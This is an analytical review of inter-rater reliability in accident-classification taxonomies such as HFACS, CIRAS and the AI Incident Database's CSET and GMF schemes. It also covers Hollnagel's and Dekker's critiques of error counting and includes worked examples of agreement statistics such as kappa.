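The Strathclyde researchers had their own scheme to test, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS), which collects safety concerns from railway staff in Britain. The university ran the pilot for the train operator ScotRail, and *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting* (2017) describes how the system went national after the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999, which killed 31 people. Staff sent in a report and then explained it in an interview, and analysts coded the transcript.

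*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) sets out the codes, which cover technical faults and three groups of human causes: those involving front-line staff, those involving supervisors and maintenance workers, and those originating in the wider organisation. There are 21 causal factors in all, including fatigue, training and equipment design.

In three trials, each with about ten transcripts, the index of concordance was 84.6%, 86.7% and 85%. Wright prints every code from the last trial, in which two analysts agreed 35 times and disagreed six times. Two of the disagreements came from one incident, where one analyst chose a rule-based error (applying the wrong rule by mistake) and the other chose a lack of knowledge. The other four were codes that only one analyst applied, such as inattention in a case that both attributed to fatigue.

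These figures count against the strongest version of the critics' view. The CIRAS codes name specific causes, and analysts agreed on them well, by a measure that doesn't count agreement that a code does not apply. The analysts had far fewer codes to choose from than O'Connor's aviators, and they worked from interviews in which the people involved explained what they had done. Ross and Plunkett report that the analysts also practiced in repeated trials, discussing unresolved cases, until agreement was satisfactory.

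But CIRAS has the same weakness that critics find in the early HFACS research. Wright thanks Ross and Wallace for their help with the trials, so people close to the scheme were testing it. The last trial also involved only 41 comparisons. A railway company's own safety staff might not have agreed as well after reading a manual.

Wallace, Ross and Davies (2003) explain in *The Application of the Hermeneutic Process to Qualitative Safety Data* that they also could not use conventional checks on the codes' accuracy, because the reports were confidential. They relied on consensus between interpreters instead.

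Reliable codes can still help spot changes. Ross and Plunkett used 40 weeks of CIRAS reports to estimate how many would normally mention front-line fatigue, then looked for weeks with unusually many. Over a 64-week period, only the week beginning 9 April 2001 crossed the warning line. It was Easter week, two weeks after the clocks went forward, and shift patterns had changed. A manager could reasonably look into that, provided the extra fatigue codes didn't simply reflect a different analyst on duty.

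### Causes of disagreement and proposed remedies

O'Connor's main explanation is that the definitions overlap. DOD-HFACS defines overconfidence as overestimating the abilities of oneself, other people or the equipment. It defines complacency as reduced attention due to, among other things, "an attitude of overconfidence". An analyst who sees one could easily report the other. In the helicopter case, though, 86% of raters chose overconfidence and 80% chose complacency, so at least 66% must have chosen both. For this pair, the overlap seems to have caused more double counting than disagreement.

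Olsen's participants could assign only one category per finding, so they did disagree where categories overlapped and the written definitions did not settle which one applied. When equipment was missing or out of date, some chose technological environment because that was the condition the controller faced, while others chose resource management because someone had failed to provide or maintain the equipment. One controller didn't know how to classify a mistake by a colleague who was acting as supervisor at the time, much as Ergai's participants had struggled with the fishing captain.

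The obvious remedy is to merge or remove codes. O'Connor thought DOD-HFACS could lose at least a third of its nanocodes, which would leave no more than 98. Long lists have also caused problems outside the military. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) evaluates a scheme with 14 broad codes and 107 specific factors for accidents in organised outdoor activities. Analysts were acceptably consistent over time but did not agree well enough with one another. This suggests they had stable but different ideas of what the codes meant, a problem that practice alone might not fix. However, Olsen's results suggest that a short list does not guarantee agreement, and every merger removes some of the detail that the nanocodes were meant to supply.

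Analysts also disagree when they have to infer something the report leaves out. O'Connor's experts thought that someone's emotional state had contributed to the fixed-wing accident, but only 34.5% of the aviators did. Some researchers now forbid such inferences. For *Patient safety in prisons*, clinicians coded only what incident reports explicitly stated. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accidents, specifies which kinds of findings count as evidence for each category. Its coders mark a category as present only if the investigation report explicitly identifies such a finding as a cause or contributing factor.

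Rules like these should make coding more consistent, but they leave the difficult judgement to whoever wrote the report. If an investigator never asked about training, the analysts will all agree that there is no evidence of poor training.

O'Connor and colleagues also want organisations to test a scheme on its intended users before adopting it widely. This matters most when a scheme moves into a new line of work. O'Connor cites an earlier analysis of 263 US Navy diving accidents in which nobody had used the category for crew resource management, a term familiar to pilots but not to divers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) is meant for every occupational community in the department.

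## The view that one incident can have several correct classifications

HFACS's developers and critics disagree about how often analysts choose the same label, but both treat different labels as a failure. The people who run the AI Incident Database (AIID) think such differences can be legitimate. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) wrote that the database does not offer "one canonical source of truth" and that "reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons" for classifying an incident differently. The AIID therefore collects several reports about each incident and hosts several taxonomies, and McGregor invited readers to contribute their own. The Deloitte report's labels in several public schemes differ in this way without contradicting one another.

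The AI Incident Database's editors are much stricter about the basic record of each incident than about the taxonomies applied to it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each incident to have one date, one title and one short description, and editors choose the names of developers, deployers and harmed parties from a controlled vocabulary. Outside contributors then add their own taxonomies. The database's *List of taxonomies* currently has three entries: a harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), and the MIT taxonomies, which software applies.

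According to the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which is on a test copy of its website, a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, and its definitions should be "clear enough to resolve classification disputes". The policy therefore allows for several taxonomies, but each one's definitions should settle disagreements among its users. This gives little support to the view that two analysts who choose different labels from the same codebook can both be correct.

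### The CSET harm taxonomy

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the second edition of CSET's taxonomy and the general framework behind it. An analyst has to find four things: someone or something that was harmed or could have been, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link exists only if the harm would not have happened without the system or if the system had behaved differently. CSET does not count a driverless metro train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 as AI harm, because staff caused it by not applying the brakes after a maintenance check. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was slow to recognise a jaywalker.

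The analyst then decides whether the harm was tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is harm that a third party can observe and verify, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. CSET divides tangible harm into three levels. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, it is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

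The AIID version does not divide intangible harm into such levels, because the line between actual and potential harm is less clear and news reports rarely give enough detail to draw it. Analysts record three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm partly because people agree more readily about tangible harm. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In October 2020, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

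CSET's process is designed to limit such differences. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review their work, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET also added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the same details. This reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work. The paper does not quantify the remaining variation.

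### Goals, Methods and Failures

CSET designed its taxonomy to inform policymakers. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* noted that the AIID still lacked "a rigorous technical taxonomy", and Pittaras and McGregor (2023) set out to supply one in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Their taxonomy, GMF, records a system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of its failure. News reports nearly always reveal the purpose, but they often leave out the technology and seldom establish the cause. Annotators therefore start with the purpose and work towards the cause, using similar incidents and their own expertise to fill the gaps.

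Pittaras and McGregor use Incident 72 to show how one incident can have several correct classifications. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The system's goal is clearly translation. News reports mentioned that Facebook had moved to neural networks and that Arabic is hard to translate because it has many dialects. The annotator looks up other translation failures in the database, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and infers that the likely causes are limited training data and distributional bias (a skew in the training examples).

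Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it, and can add a comment explaining why they chose it. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as almost certain and "potential" as probable. Among the first 41 incidents, 49% of labels were known and 51% were potential, and the incidents averaged 3.78 technical causes each.

Whether a cause is marked "known" or "potential" makes a large difference to any count. The GMF page lists distributional bias as a known cause of 39 incidents and a potential cause of 25, so a researcher could reasonably report either 39 cases or 64. "Limited dataset" is the most common potential cause, with 26 incidents, but is not among the five most common known causes.

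These marks record how sure an annotator is, not whether annotators agree. Two people can each be almost certain and name different causes. The method also makes agreement harder to measure, because annotators who look up earlier labels are not working independently. If someone mislabels an early translation failure, later annotators may copy the mistake. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels chosen by people with other kinds of expertise. That might help them notice what they had missed, but it would probably raise agreement even when it did not improve accuracy.

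### How much of the database has labels

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with labels from CSET's second edition (less than 29%) and 188 with GMF labels (about 25%) in a database of more than 750 incidents. At least 348 incidents had neither set of labels, even if no incident had both.

CSET (2023) gives a higher total on a repository page that it later updated. It reports nearly 300 incidents annotated between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work stopped. CSET doesn't explain the difference there, though some of the annotations may never have been published.

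In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy had been applied across the full AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor wrote in 2021 that CSET had applied the first edition of its taxonomy to every incident then in the database. But that edition has only 100 annotated incidents, and by June 2023 the AIID had more than 540.

It would not make sense for every scheme to cover every incident. GMF classifies technical failures, and Paeth and colleagues point out that the AIID also includes deepfakes and other misuse in which the software may have worked as intended. But the gaps in coverage weaken the case for allowing several classifications in practice, because many incidents have no label from either CSET or GMF, let alone several that a reader could compare.

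### Separate labels for each annotator

The AI Incident Database (AIID) also has separate taxonomy entries for individual CSET annotators, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Most projects publish only the final label. The separate entries are useful because anyone could compare two annotators' answers for each incident and calculate how often they agreed.

Nobody appears to have published such a figure. It should be fairly easy to calculate for the many questions with fixed answers such as "yes", "no" and "maybe". If different pairs of annotators handled different incidents, Krippendorff's alpha would suit the data. The main uncertainty is whether the entries preserve each annotator's original answers. If annotators changed their answers after peer review, the result would overstate how much they agreed on their own. A high figure would show that people can apply CSET's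 questions about harm consistently, but not that they could agree on whether a case was overreliance or unpreparedness.

### Disagreement as information

Researchers who label data for training and testing AI systems often have several people label each item and use the majority's choice. Some argue for keeping the individual answers instead, because using only the majority's choice throws away information, especially when the question is ambiguous or depends on people's values, such as whether a comment is offensive.

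Suppose ten analysts all classify one incident as overreliance, but only six of them classify a second incident that way. A majority vote gives both incidents the same label. Someone with the individual answers can see that the second incident is contested, and can check whether the four dissenters have something in common. If all four had worked in the industry concerned, for example, they might have noticed something the other six missed.

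Pittaras and McGregor make a similar argument about AI incidents, treating strong disagreement between annotators as a sign that the system and the causes of its failure are opaque and hard to diagnose. That is plausible, but annotators would also disagree if a category were vague or if one of them had read carelessly, and we can't tell from the disagreement alone which of these happened.

Asking the same analysts to classify an incident again would help distinguish settled disagreement from inconsistency. Some of the disagreement in Ergai's test of HFACS probably came from analysts changing their own answers, whereas the analysts who tested the scheme for outdoor accidents seemed to hold settled but different views. A settled view can still rest on a misunderstanding, and the best way to find out is to read the analysts' reasons. Another annotator can use GMF's comments and supporting passages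 to check whether the evidence supports the label.

### Telling a difference of purpose from an error

McGregor's argument is most convincing when analysts are answering different questions. A GMF annotator can attribute the Facebook mistranslation to distributional bias while a CSET annotator records the arrest as a violation of the man's rights, and neither needs to change their answer. CSET has also asked different questions of the same data. Its earlier taxonomy classified the harm itself, while Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* used AIID reports to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm.

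Analysts can also answer the same question differently because they define its terms differently. A formula that US hospitals used for decades to estimate kidney function included a multiplier for race, which led it to underestimate the risk to Black patients. CSET does not count this as AI harm, because its definition of AI excludes simple formulas. An organisation that studied harm from algorithms in general would count it, and both would be right by their own definitions.

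Different answers are harder to defend when analysts share a definition. In the football case, either answer is reasonable as long as the codebook doesn't specify whether brief embarrassment or disappointment counts as harm. Once it does, an annotator who ignores the rule has made an error, even if the rule is bad.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the codebook contains an error. One question in CSET's published field descriptions is whether developers or researchers tested a system in operational conditions. Under the definition, annotators should answer both "yes" and "no" if the test took place in controlled conditions. The "yes" instruction was probably copied by mistake from the previous question. If annotators worked from this wording, two careful people could have given opposite answers, and their disagreement would not be evidence about the incident or their values.

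Analysts may also disagree because they don't have all the facts. Reasonable people can classify an incident differently, as McGregor claims, but some of them can still be wrong. For example, an analyst who relied on the early transcription story about Deloitte's report would have been reasonable but wrong. When evidence is limited, a "potential" or "unclear" label is more accurate than a confident one. Annotators using CSET's first edition chose "unclear" for 24 of 100 incidents when asked whether the harm was deliberate, according to the AI Incident Database.

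### Comparing incidents over time

The main practical objection to hosting many taxonomies is that it makes incidents hard to compare. Hoffmann and Frase cite the AIID and a similar public collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository. Both show a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differ substantially, probably because their definitions of harm and methods of collecting reports differ. Researchers who use different sources may therefore make different recommendations without being able to tell why.

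Changing a definition can change how incidents are distributed across sectors as well as the total. CSET's charts compare all the incidents its annotators classified with those that met its definition of AI harm. When only the incidents that met the definition are counted, the number in arts, entertainment and recreation falls from 35 to 19, while the number in law enforcement falls only from 16 to 14.

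Some researchers and governments therefore want more standardisation. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a single format and set of categories. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 common criteria but lets countries adapt their approach to domestic law.

Sidhu and colleagues reply that having many taxonomies does less damage than having many legal definitions. Governments eventually have to reconcile conflicting definitions of an incident, because these determine who must report what. Taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. This is a good answer to the worry that CSET and GMF labels don't match, since nobody needs to convert a financial loss into a type of software fault.

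This view is less useful to someone who wants to know whether overreliance is becoming more common. Tracking that requires one taxonomy that analysts apply the same way every year, but CSET replaced the first edition of its taxonomy and then stopped annotating incidents.

Imposing a single taxonomy would not fully solve this problem either. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on technology that predates transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories would keep them useful but prevent comparison with earlier years. Comparisons over time can also be unreliable in the AIID's shared record. Atherton and McGregor warn that its counts can change without any new incident when editors merge duplicate names, and they advise researchers to note the date of the data they used.

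Hoffmann and Frase suggest a compromise in which organisations adapt a common framework and document every change, so that others can match up the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID reports, already does something similar, taking ten of its 13 harm categories from CSET's taxonomy and adding three. Matching categories makes it easier to combine data, but if two teams interpret the same definition differently, their totals will still differ for reasons that aren't in the documentation.

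## The view that a taxonomy finds what it was built to look for

Some safety researchers, the best known being Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, doubt that agreement between analysts is good evidence about accidents. They argue that the people who write a scheme decide in advance what can count as a cause, so even perfect agreement would show only that the scheme's users share a model of how accidents happen. Hollnagel calls this "What You Look For Is What You Find".

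Suppose ten analysts classify the Deloitte report with the three working categories, and all ten choose overreliance. They may be right about the staff, but they couldn't have recorded factors such as a tight deadline or a tool that formats an invented reference exactly like a real one, because no category covers them. This goes further than the usual warning that reliable labels may not be valid, because better evidence can correct an analyst who picked the wrong category but can't help much if the right one doesn't exist.

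### Eight investigation manuals

Many investigators learn their model of accidents from a manual. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight of these manuals on their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor they covered, and the steps in an investigation.

Hollnagel divides accident models into three types. In a simple linear model, one event sets off the next, like a row of dominoes. In a complex linear model, several failures combine, some recent and some long hidden. The Swiss cheese model behind HFACS is the usual example. In a non-linear model, an accident can emerge from ordinary variations in how people and equipment work, even if nothing has failed in the usual sense.

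All eight manuals used complex linear models. They generally covered a fairly broad range of factors, including people, technology, organisation and information, but by Hollnagel's classification they left out non-linear accidents. An investigator following any of them would look for things that had gone wrong and could easily overlook a combination of normal actions. Comparing reports from investigators who used different manuals would not reveal the gap, since all the manuals shared it.

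In a later Swedish report, *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) wrote that the manuals and policy documents strongly supported analysing accidents and writing reports. Support for designing, introducing and following up remedies was weaker and more varied. The 2009 paper describes a second principle, "What You Find Is What You Fix", which the same researchers later questioned in *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010).

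A study of manuals is only indirect evidence for Hollnagel's principle. It shows what investigators are told to look for, but not what they would have found with other instructions. And because all eight manuals used the same type of model, the study could not compare the effects of different types.

Investigators don't simply follow the manual, either. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed investigators and found that the factors that cause accidents can also affect investigations, making a broad method much narrower in practice. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010) surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. The investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents, and thought they had rather few staff to support their work.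 Those beliefs and shortages will affect any later coding of their reports, whatever taxonomy the analyst uses.

### How a judgement becomes a cause

*Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (Dekker, 2007) mainly criticises the practice of counting human errors to measure safety, and makes fun of it with a deliberately absurd calculation. The United States had about 700,000 doctors, and by the higher of two official estimates medical errors killed 98,000 people a year, or 0.14 per doctor. The country's 80 million gun owners caused about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or 0.000019 each. By this measure, doctors are about 7,500 times as dangerous. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison ignores almost everything about what doctors do. Dekker objects that organisations seriously compare hospitals or airlines by counting errors in much the same way.

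The argument about causes starts with the observer, who calls an action an error by comparing it with some standard, often knowing that the outcome was bad. Massaiu (2006) likewise treats statements about error as normative, with standards that depend on the analyst's theory of human performance. An analyst then files the action under a heading such as "flawed decision making", and someone else counts the actions under each heading and reports flawed decisions as a leading cause of accidents. By then the judgement looks like a finding about the world, although nobody has learned anything more about why the person acted that way.

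Dekker thinks this makes many explanations circular. One well-known account of aviation safety lists flawed decision making among the causes of error, but a flawed decision is itself an error. The working definition of overreliance has a related weakness, because it requires that harm followed. If the language model had happened to complete every citation correctly, Deloitte's staff could have behaved exactly the same way and analysts would have had no incident to classify.

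The best evidence in Dekker's paper comes from a study that Hollnagel and Amalberti published in 2001. Pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers watched other controllers at work and recorded errors using the same taxonomy, after the same training. The two groups recorded substantially different numbers and kinds of error, and very few errors appeared in both sets of records. The observing controllers tended to attribute errors to working conditions, such as the interface, staffing or lack of time, while the psychologists preferred mental causes, such as working memory or lapses of attention. The controllers being watched then said that some of these errors were deliberate ways of handling problems that the observers had not noticed.

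This supports the idea that observers find what they are used to looking for. But it fits less well with a strict version of Hollnagel's principle, because everyone had the same taxonomy and still found different things. The observers' professions seem to have mattered at least as much as the list of categories. A defender of HFACS could also treat the result as ordinary unreliability and ask for more training. Dekker expects that response and replies that training would produce agreement by teaching everyone the same way of seeing. Ergai's rule about coding only what a statement literally describes does something like this.

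Dekker also makes a stronger claim, that there is no single reality for the observers to get right, which is hard to accept and which the argument doesn't need. If a controller planned an action in advance, then "attentional lapse" is a false description of it, and asking the controller is a good way to find out whether it was planned. Dekker also mentions that flight crews missed more than half of the errors that observers recorded in cockpits, and considers it arrogant to conclude that the observers knew better. But an observer can be right that a pilot entered the wrong altitude even if the pilot didn't notice.

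Dekker's more practical advice is to treat an error as the start of an investigation instead of its conclusion. In a field guide for investigators, Dekker (2017) recommends reconstructing how the situation developed around people and how it looked to them at the time. Dekker's *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47* traces human factors research in aviation back to work of this kind. Just after the Second World War, Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones found that cockpit design systematically influenced pilots' mistakes, such as confusing the controls for the flaps and the landing gear. Anyone who had stopped at "pilot error" would have had no reason to redesign the controls.

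### The person beside the automation

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has a similar worry about people who work alongside automated systems. She uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

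The same analysis applies to "overreliance", which places the failure in the user's conduct. An analyst could describe many of the same incidents as a system presenting unreliable output convincingly. That description would direct attention to the developer, but none of the three working categories expresses it. "Inconsistency" comes closest, but it wouldn't cover a tool that was convincingly wrong every time.

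The driverless train crash in Delhi is an even clearer case. CSET excludes it from AI harm because staff had not applied the brakes. This may be a sensible way to limit a database to failures of AI, but it also removes the incident from the count once someone has attributed it to the staff, and nobody using the count will ask why the train could move without working brakes.

Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but that doesn't mean users are never at fault. If Deloitte did train its staff to check AI output, they had more control over the outcome than a pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects. Not all taxonomies lean towards blaming the user, either. The software that assigned the AI Incident Database's MIT labels listed the AI as the cause of the Deloitte incident, which leaves out the people who used it. And an analyst who treats overreliance as a behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues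 do, can record it without deciding who is responsible.

### What different methods find

If Hollnagel is right, analysts who use different methods should find different causes. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, reviewed 73 studies from 1990 to 2018 that used one of four methods:

| Method | Studies | What the analyst looks for | What the studies found |
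|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS | 43 | Failures in fixed categories on four levels | Skill-based errors in 54% of accidents and decision errors in 37% |
| AcciMap | 20 | Decisions and conditions on (usually) six levels, from government to equipment, with no fixed categories | On average, 13.4 factors in physical processes and people's activities, but 3.2 in government policy |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | Safety controls and feedback that were missing or inadequate | On average, 49 flaws, typically at company level or below |
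| FRAM | 4 | Everyday activities whose normal variations combined | Between 9 and 95 activities per study |

The HFACS percentages come from the 22 studies that reported enough detail, and the AcciMap averages come from 16 studies. The HFACS figures are rough, partly because two of the 22 studies, both by Li and Harris, used the same 523 accidents.

Some of the differences follow from the methods. The engineer Nancy Leveson's method, STAMP-CAST, treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, so its users report failures of control. FRAM, Hollnagel's own method, has no category for errors, so its users don't count any. The 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* allows a rough comparison. Two teams using AcciMap listed 29 and 28 contributing factors, while a team using STAMP-CAST listed 52 flaws. But factors and flaws are different units, so these totals don't show how far the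 teams disagreed about why the ferry sank.

HFACS's own history is better evidence, because the 2001 version had no categories for the environment. In the 20 studies that reported on the physical environment, analysts found that it contributed to about 31% of accidents, making it the third most common of 18 categories. Two analysts using the older version could have agreed on every label and still had no category in which to record it. Adding the category may also have led some analysts to mention bad weather that made little difference.

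However, the review's main finding suggests that categories are only part of the problem. Users of AcciMap have no fixed list of failures to choose from, and the method directs them to look at regulators and government. They still found most factors close to the accident, as users of HFACS and STAMP-CAST did. Hulme and colleagues think this probably reflects the information available to analysts more than the causes of accidents, and they call for better reporting systems. Analysts who know an AI incident only from a few news stories must face the same limit.

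Results also varied between studies that used the same taxonomy, so the taxonomy alone did not determine them. In studies using HFACS, the share of accidents that analysts linked to organisational processes differed by 24 percentage points between aviation and other industries. The industries may really differ, or their investigators may write different kinds of report.

### The reply from people who use taxonomies

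People who use taxonomies reply that they can't count or compare incidents without shared categories. A report for the FAA describes a joint project with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to harmonise HFACS with another error scheme. It argues that preventing human error starts with understanding where it occurs and which features of the system contribute to it. *Human Factors in Incident Investigation and Analysis* (2002), a workshop paper whose contributors included Shappell and Wiegmann, argues that investigating incidents helps to identify safety problems. It opens with the claim that at least 80% of offshore and maritime incidents involve human error. This claim also illustrates Dekker's objection, because the figure depends on what investigators were willing to call an error.

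They can also point out that three of the four levels in HFACS concern something other than the operator's unsafe act. But Dekker sees "inadequate supervision" as another judgement about what somebody failed to do, one that moves the blame up a level without explaining why the supervisor's choices made sense at the time. That seems right about the label on its own, but an investigator can still use the label to decide where to look next. A safety team that sees inadequate supervision in a quarter of its accidents has a reason to talk to supervisors.

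Dekker admits that critics have trouble offering a replacement. He suggests studying how organisations create safety and how they lose it, for example by dismissing another company's accident as irrelevant because its equipment or managers were different. He concedes that such patterns may be no more real than the errors they would replace. An organisation that wanted to know whether it was dismissing more warnings than last year would still need a codebook to define what counts as a dismissal and a reliability test to check that two people could recognise one.

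Massaiu takes a position between the two, accepting that error depends on standards and theories but suggesting ways of working with them that would make error analyses better and more accountable. *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that research on error has been useful but should now move from individual mistakes to failures of whole systems. For AI incidents, a codebook could state which model of accidents it assumes and let analysts record causes that fit none of its categories. If many of those entries described, say, misleading product design, the codebook's editors would have evidence that it lacked a category, which a kappa value could not provide.

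## Why studies of the same accident taxonomy reach opposite results

HFACS's developers and critics disagree partly about how to read the same studies. In 2015, Cohen and colleagues reviewed 14 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2001 and 2014, that reported how far analysts using HFACS agreed. They concluded that most showed acceptable reliability. But eight of the 14 had not set out to test reliability, and some measured agreement only as a quality check before analysing accidents. Cohen and colleagues rated four of the other six as favourable and two as unfavourable, while Burnham, the Air Force critic, counted one favourable and five unfavourable.

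Cohen and colleagues and Burnham reach different counts because they judged the three DOD-HFACS studies by different measures, though neither disputed the analysts' answers. Cohen and colleagues used overall agreement, which was acceptable, while Burnham used agreement on the causes that analysts selected, which was poor.

Without those three studies, Burnham's tally is two unfavourable studies and one favourable. One of the unfavourable studies, by Olsen and Shorrock, used the Australian military's version of the taxonomy, which leaves only two papers in the review that were designed to test the original categories. Li and Harris found good agreement between two raters, while Olsen found poor agreement among seven.

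### What the 2015 review can explain

Cohen and colleagues found that reliability was higher with more training, larger samples and fewer departures from the original scheme. The evidence on training is suggestive. Analysts in the two unfavourable studies had the least formal teaching, but two railway studies in the review also relied on a brief overview and self-paced material and reached moderate to good agreement. Some of the favourable papers gave no details of training.

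Five of the 14 papers used modified versions of HFACS. The review rated one of these five unreliable, compared with one of the nine that used the original, which is too small a difference to show a pattern. If Burnham is right about the DOD-HFACS studies, four of the five modified versions were unreliable. His objection, though meant as a criticism of HFACS, would then strengthen the review's advice to stick to the original scheme.

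The finding on sample size is the weakest. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of agreement, but it doesn't make two people agree more often, except perhaps by giving them more practice. The review also counts different things as the sample in different studies. It lists 47 items for O'Connor, which matches the 21 codes the experts applied to one accident plus the 26 they applied to the other. It lists 147 for O'Connor and colleagues, which is the number of nanocodes in the scheme, although the officers classified a single incident. It gives no sample size for the two unfavourable studies, so it cannot show that they were small.

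### The designs side by side

| Study | Material | Labels available | Training | Raters | Main statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Harris | Descriptions of 523 accidents | 18 categories | 10 hours | 2 | Cohen's kappa | Favourable |
| Ergai | 95 ready-made causes, one sentence each | 4 levels, 19 categories | Two-day workshop | 125 | Krippendorff's alpha | Favourable |
| Olsen | 14 reports with findings already marked | 4 levels, 19 categories | Workbook, 2–7 hours | 7 | Percentage agreement | Unfavourable |
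| O'Connor | Summary of one accident | 147 nanocodes | 2 hours | 123 | rwg | Unfavourable |
| O'Connor and colleagues | Interview about one incident | 147 nanocodes | 4 hours | 22 | Fleiss' kappa | Unfavourable |
| O'Connor and Walker | Evidence from one accident | 147 nanocodes | 2 hours | 204, in 30 groups | A variant of kappa | Unfavourable |

Analysts in the DOD-HFACS studies had less training and a much longer list of codes than those in the favourable studies, and they had to find the causes themselves before classifying them. In his reply to Burnham, Shappell attributed the low agreement to these differences and to the small number of accidents. He may be right, but because the studies differ in several ways at once, they can't show which reason mattered most.

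Olsen and Ergai are easier to compare. Both used the original 19 categories, told analysts which causes to classify, and reported how often two analysts chose the same category. This was about 36% of the time in Olsen and 69% in Ergai. The nanocodes, the search for causes and the choice of statistic can't explain this gap. The review gives the same results for Olsen's two groups as the retracted copy of the paper, so there is little reason left to doubt them.

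Training may explain the opposite results, since Ergai's participants had two days with instructors and Olsen's had a workbook. The material also differed, because Ergai's researchers chose statements for their clarity, whereas Olsen's analysts read working incident reports. Even some of Ergai's statements combined two causes, such as one about an electrical operator who "got distracted by an external noise" and forgot to take readings. Most participants called this a skill-based error, but many chose physical environment because of the noise or adverse mental state because of the distraction. On six statements, fewer than half of the participants chose the expected category, and many of those six also combined two causes. Incident reports probably contain many such sentences.

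Coding is even harder when coders must also identify the causes. In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, risk managers in organised outdoor activities identified the causes of each incident and then coded them. They could do this across all parts of the system, but had trouble choosing codes at the second and third levels of detail.

Trained analysts can also agree reasonably well on material other than accident reports if they have a limited set of categories to choose from. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts apply HFACS to observations from heart operations at two hospital systems. Kappa was 0.635 and 0.642 in the two studies, and 0.660 and 0.726 for preconditions for unsafe acts alone. However, the researchers included HFACS's developers, as they did in Ergai's study.

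### How scoring changes the result

Agreement percentages from different studies may not be comparable even when the studies use the same taxonomy. Olsen counted how often two analysts chose the same category out of 19. For each category, Li and Harris counted how often both analysts marked it present or both marked it absent.

Suppose we scored Olsen's analysts in the second way. Two analysts who chose different categories for a finding would disagree about those two categories but agree that the other 17 did not apply, so they would score 17 out of 19, or 89%. Averaged over all the findings, Olsen's 36% agreement would become about 93% and Ergai's 69% would become about 97%. The gap between the studies would almost disappear.

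Correcting for chance removes most of this illusion. Kappa for Olsen's analysts could have been at most about 0.32, even if they had used all 19 categories equally often. Li and Harris's average was 0.67, so their analysts do seem to have agreed more than Olsen's.

### Why rare categories mislead

The problem is worst for categories that analysts seldom use. Suppose two analysts read 100 incidents and decide whether each involved a supervisory violation. They agree that one did and that 93 did not. They disagree on the other six, with each analyst alone saying yes to three.

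Analysts A and B agree on whether 94 of the 100 incidents involved a supervisory violation. But each says yes only 4% of the time, so they would agree on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923 of the incidents by chance. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. B agreed with A on only one of the four incidents that A called a supervisory violation, so a manager who wanted to investigate supervisors would get very different lists from the two analysts.

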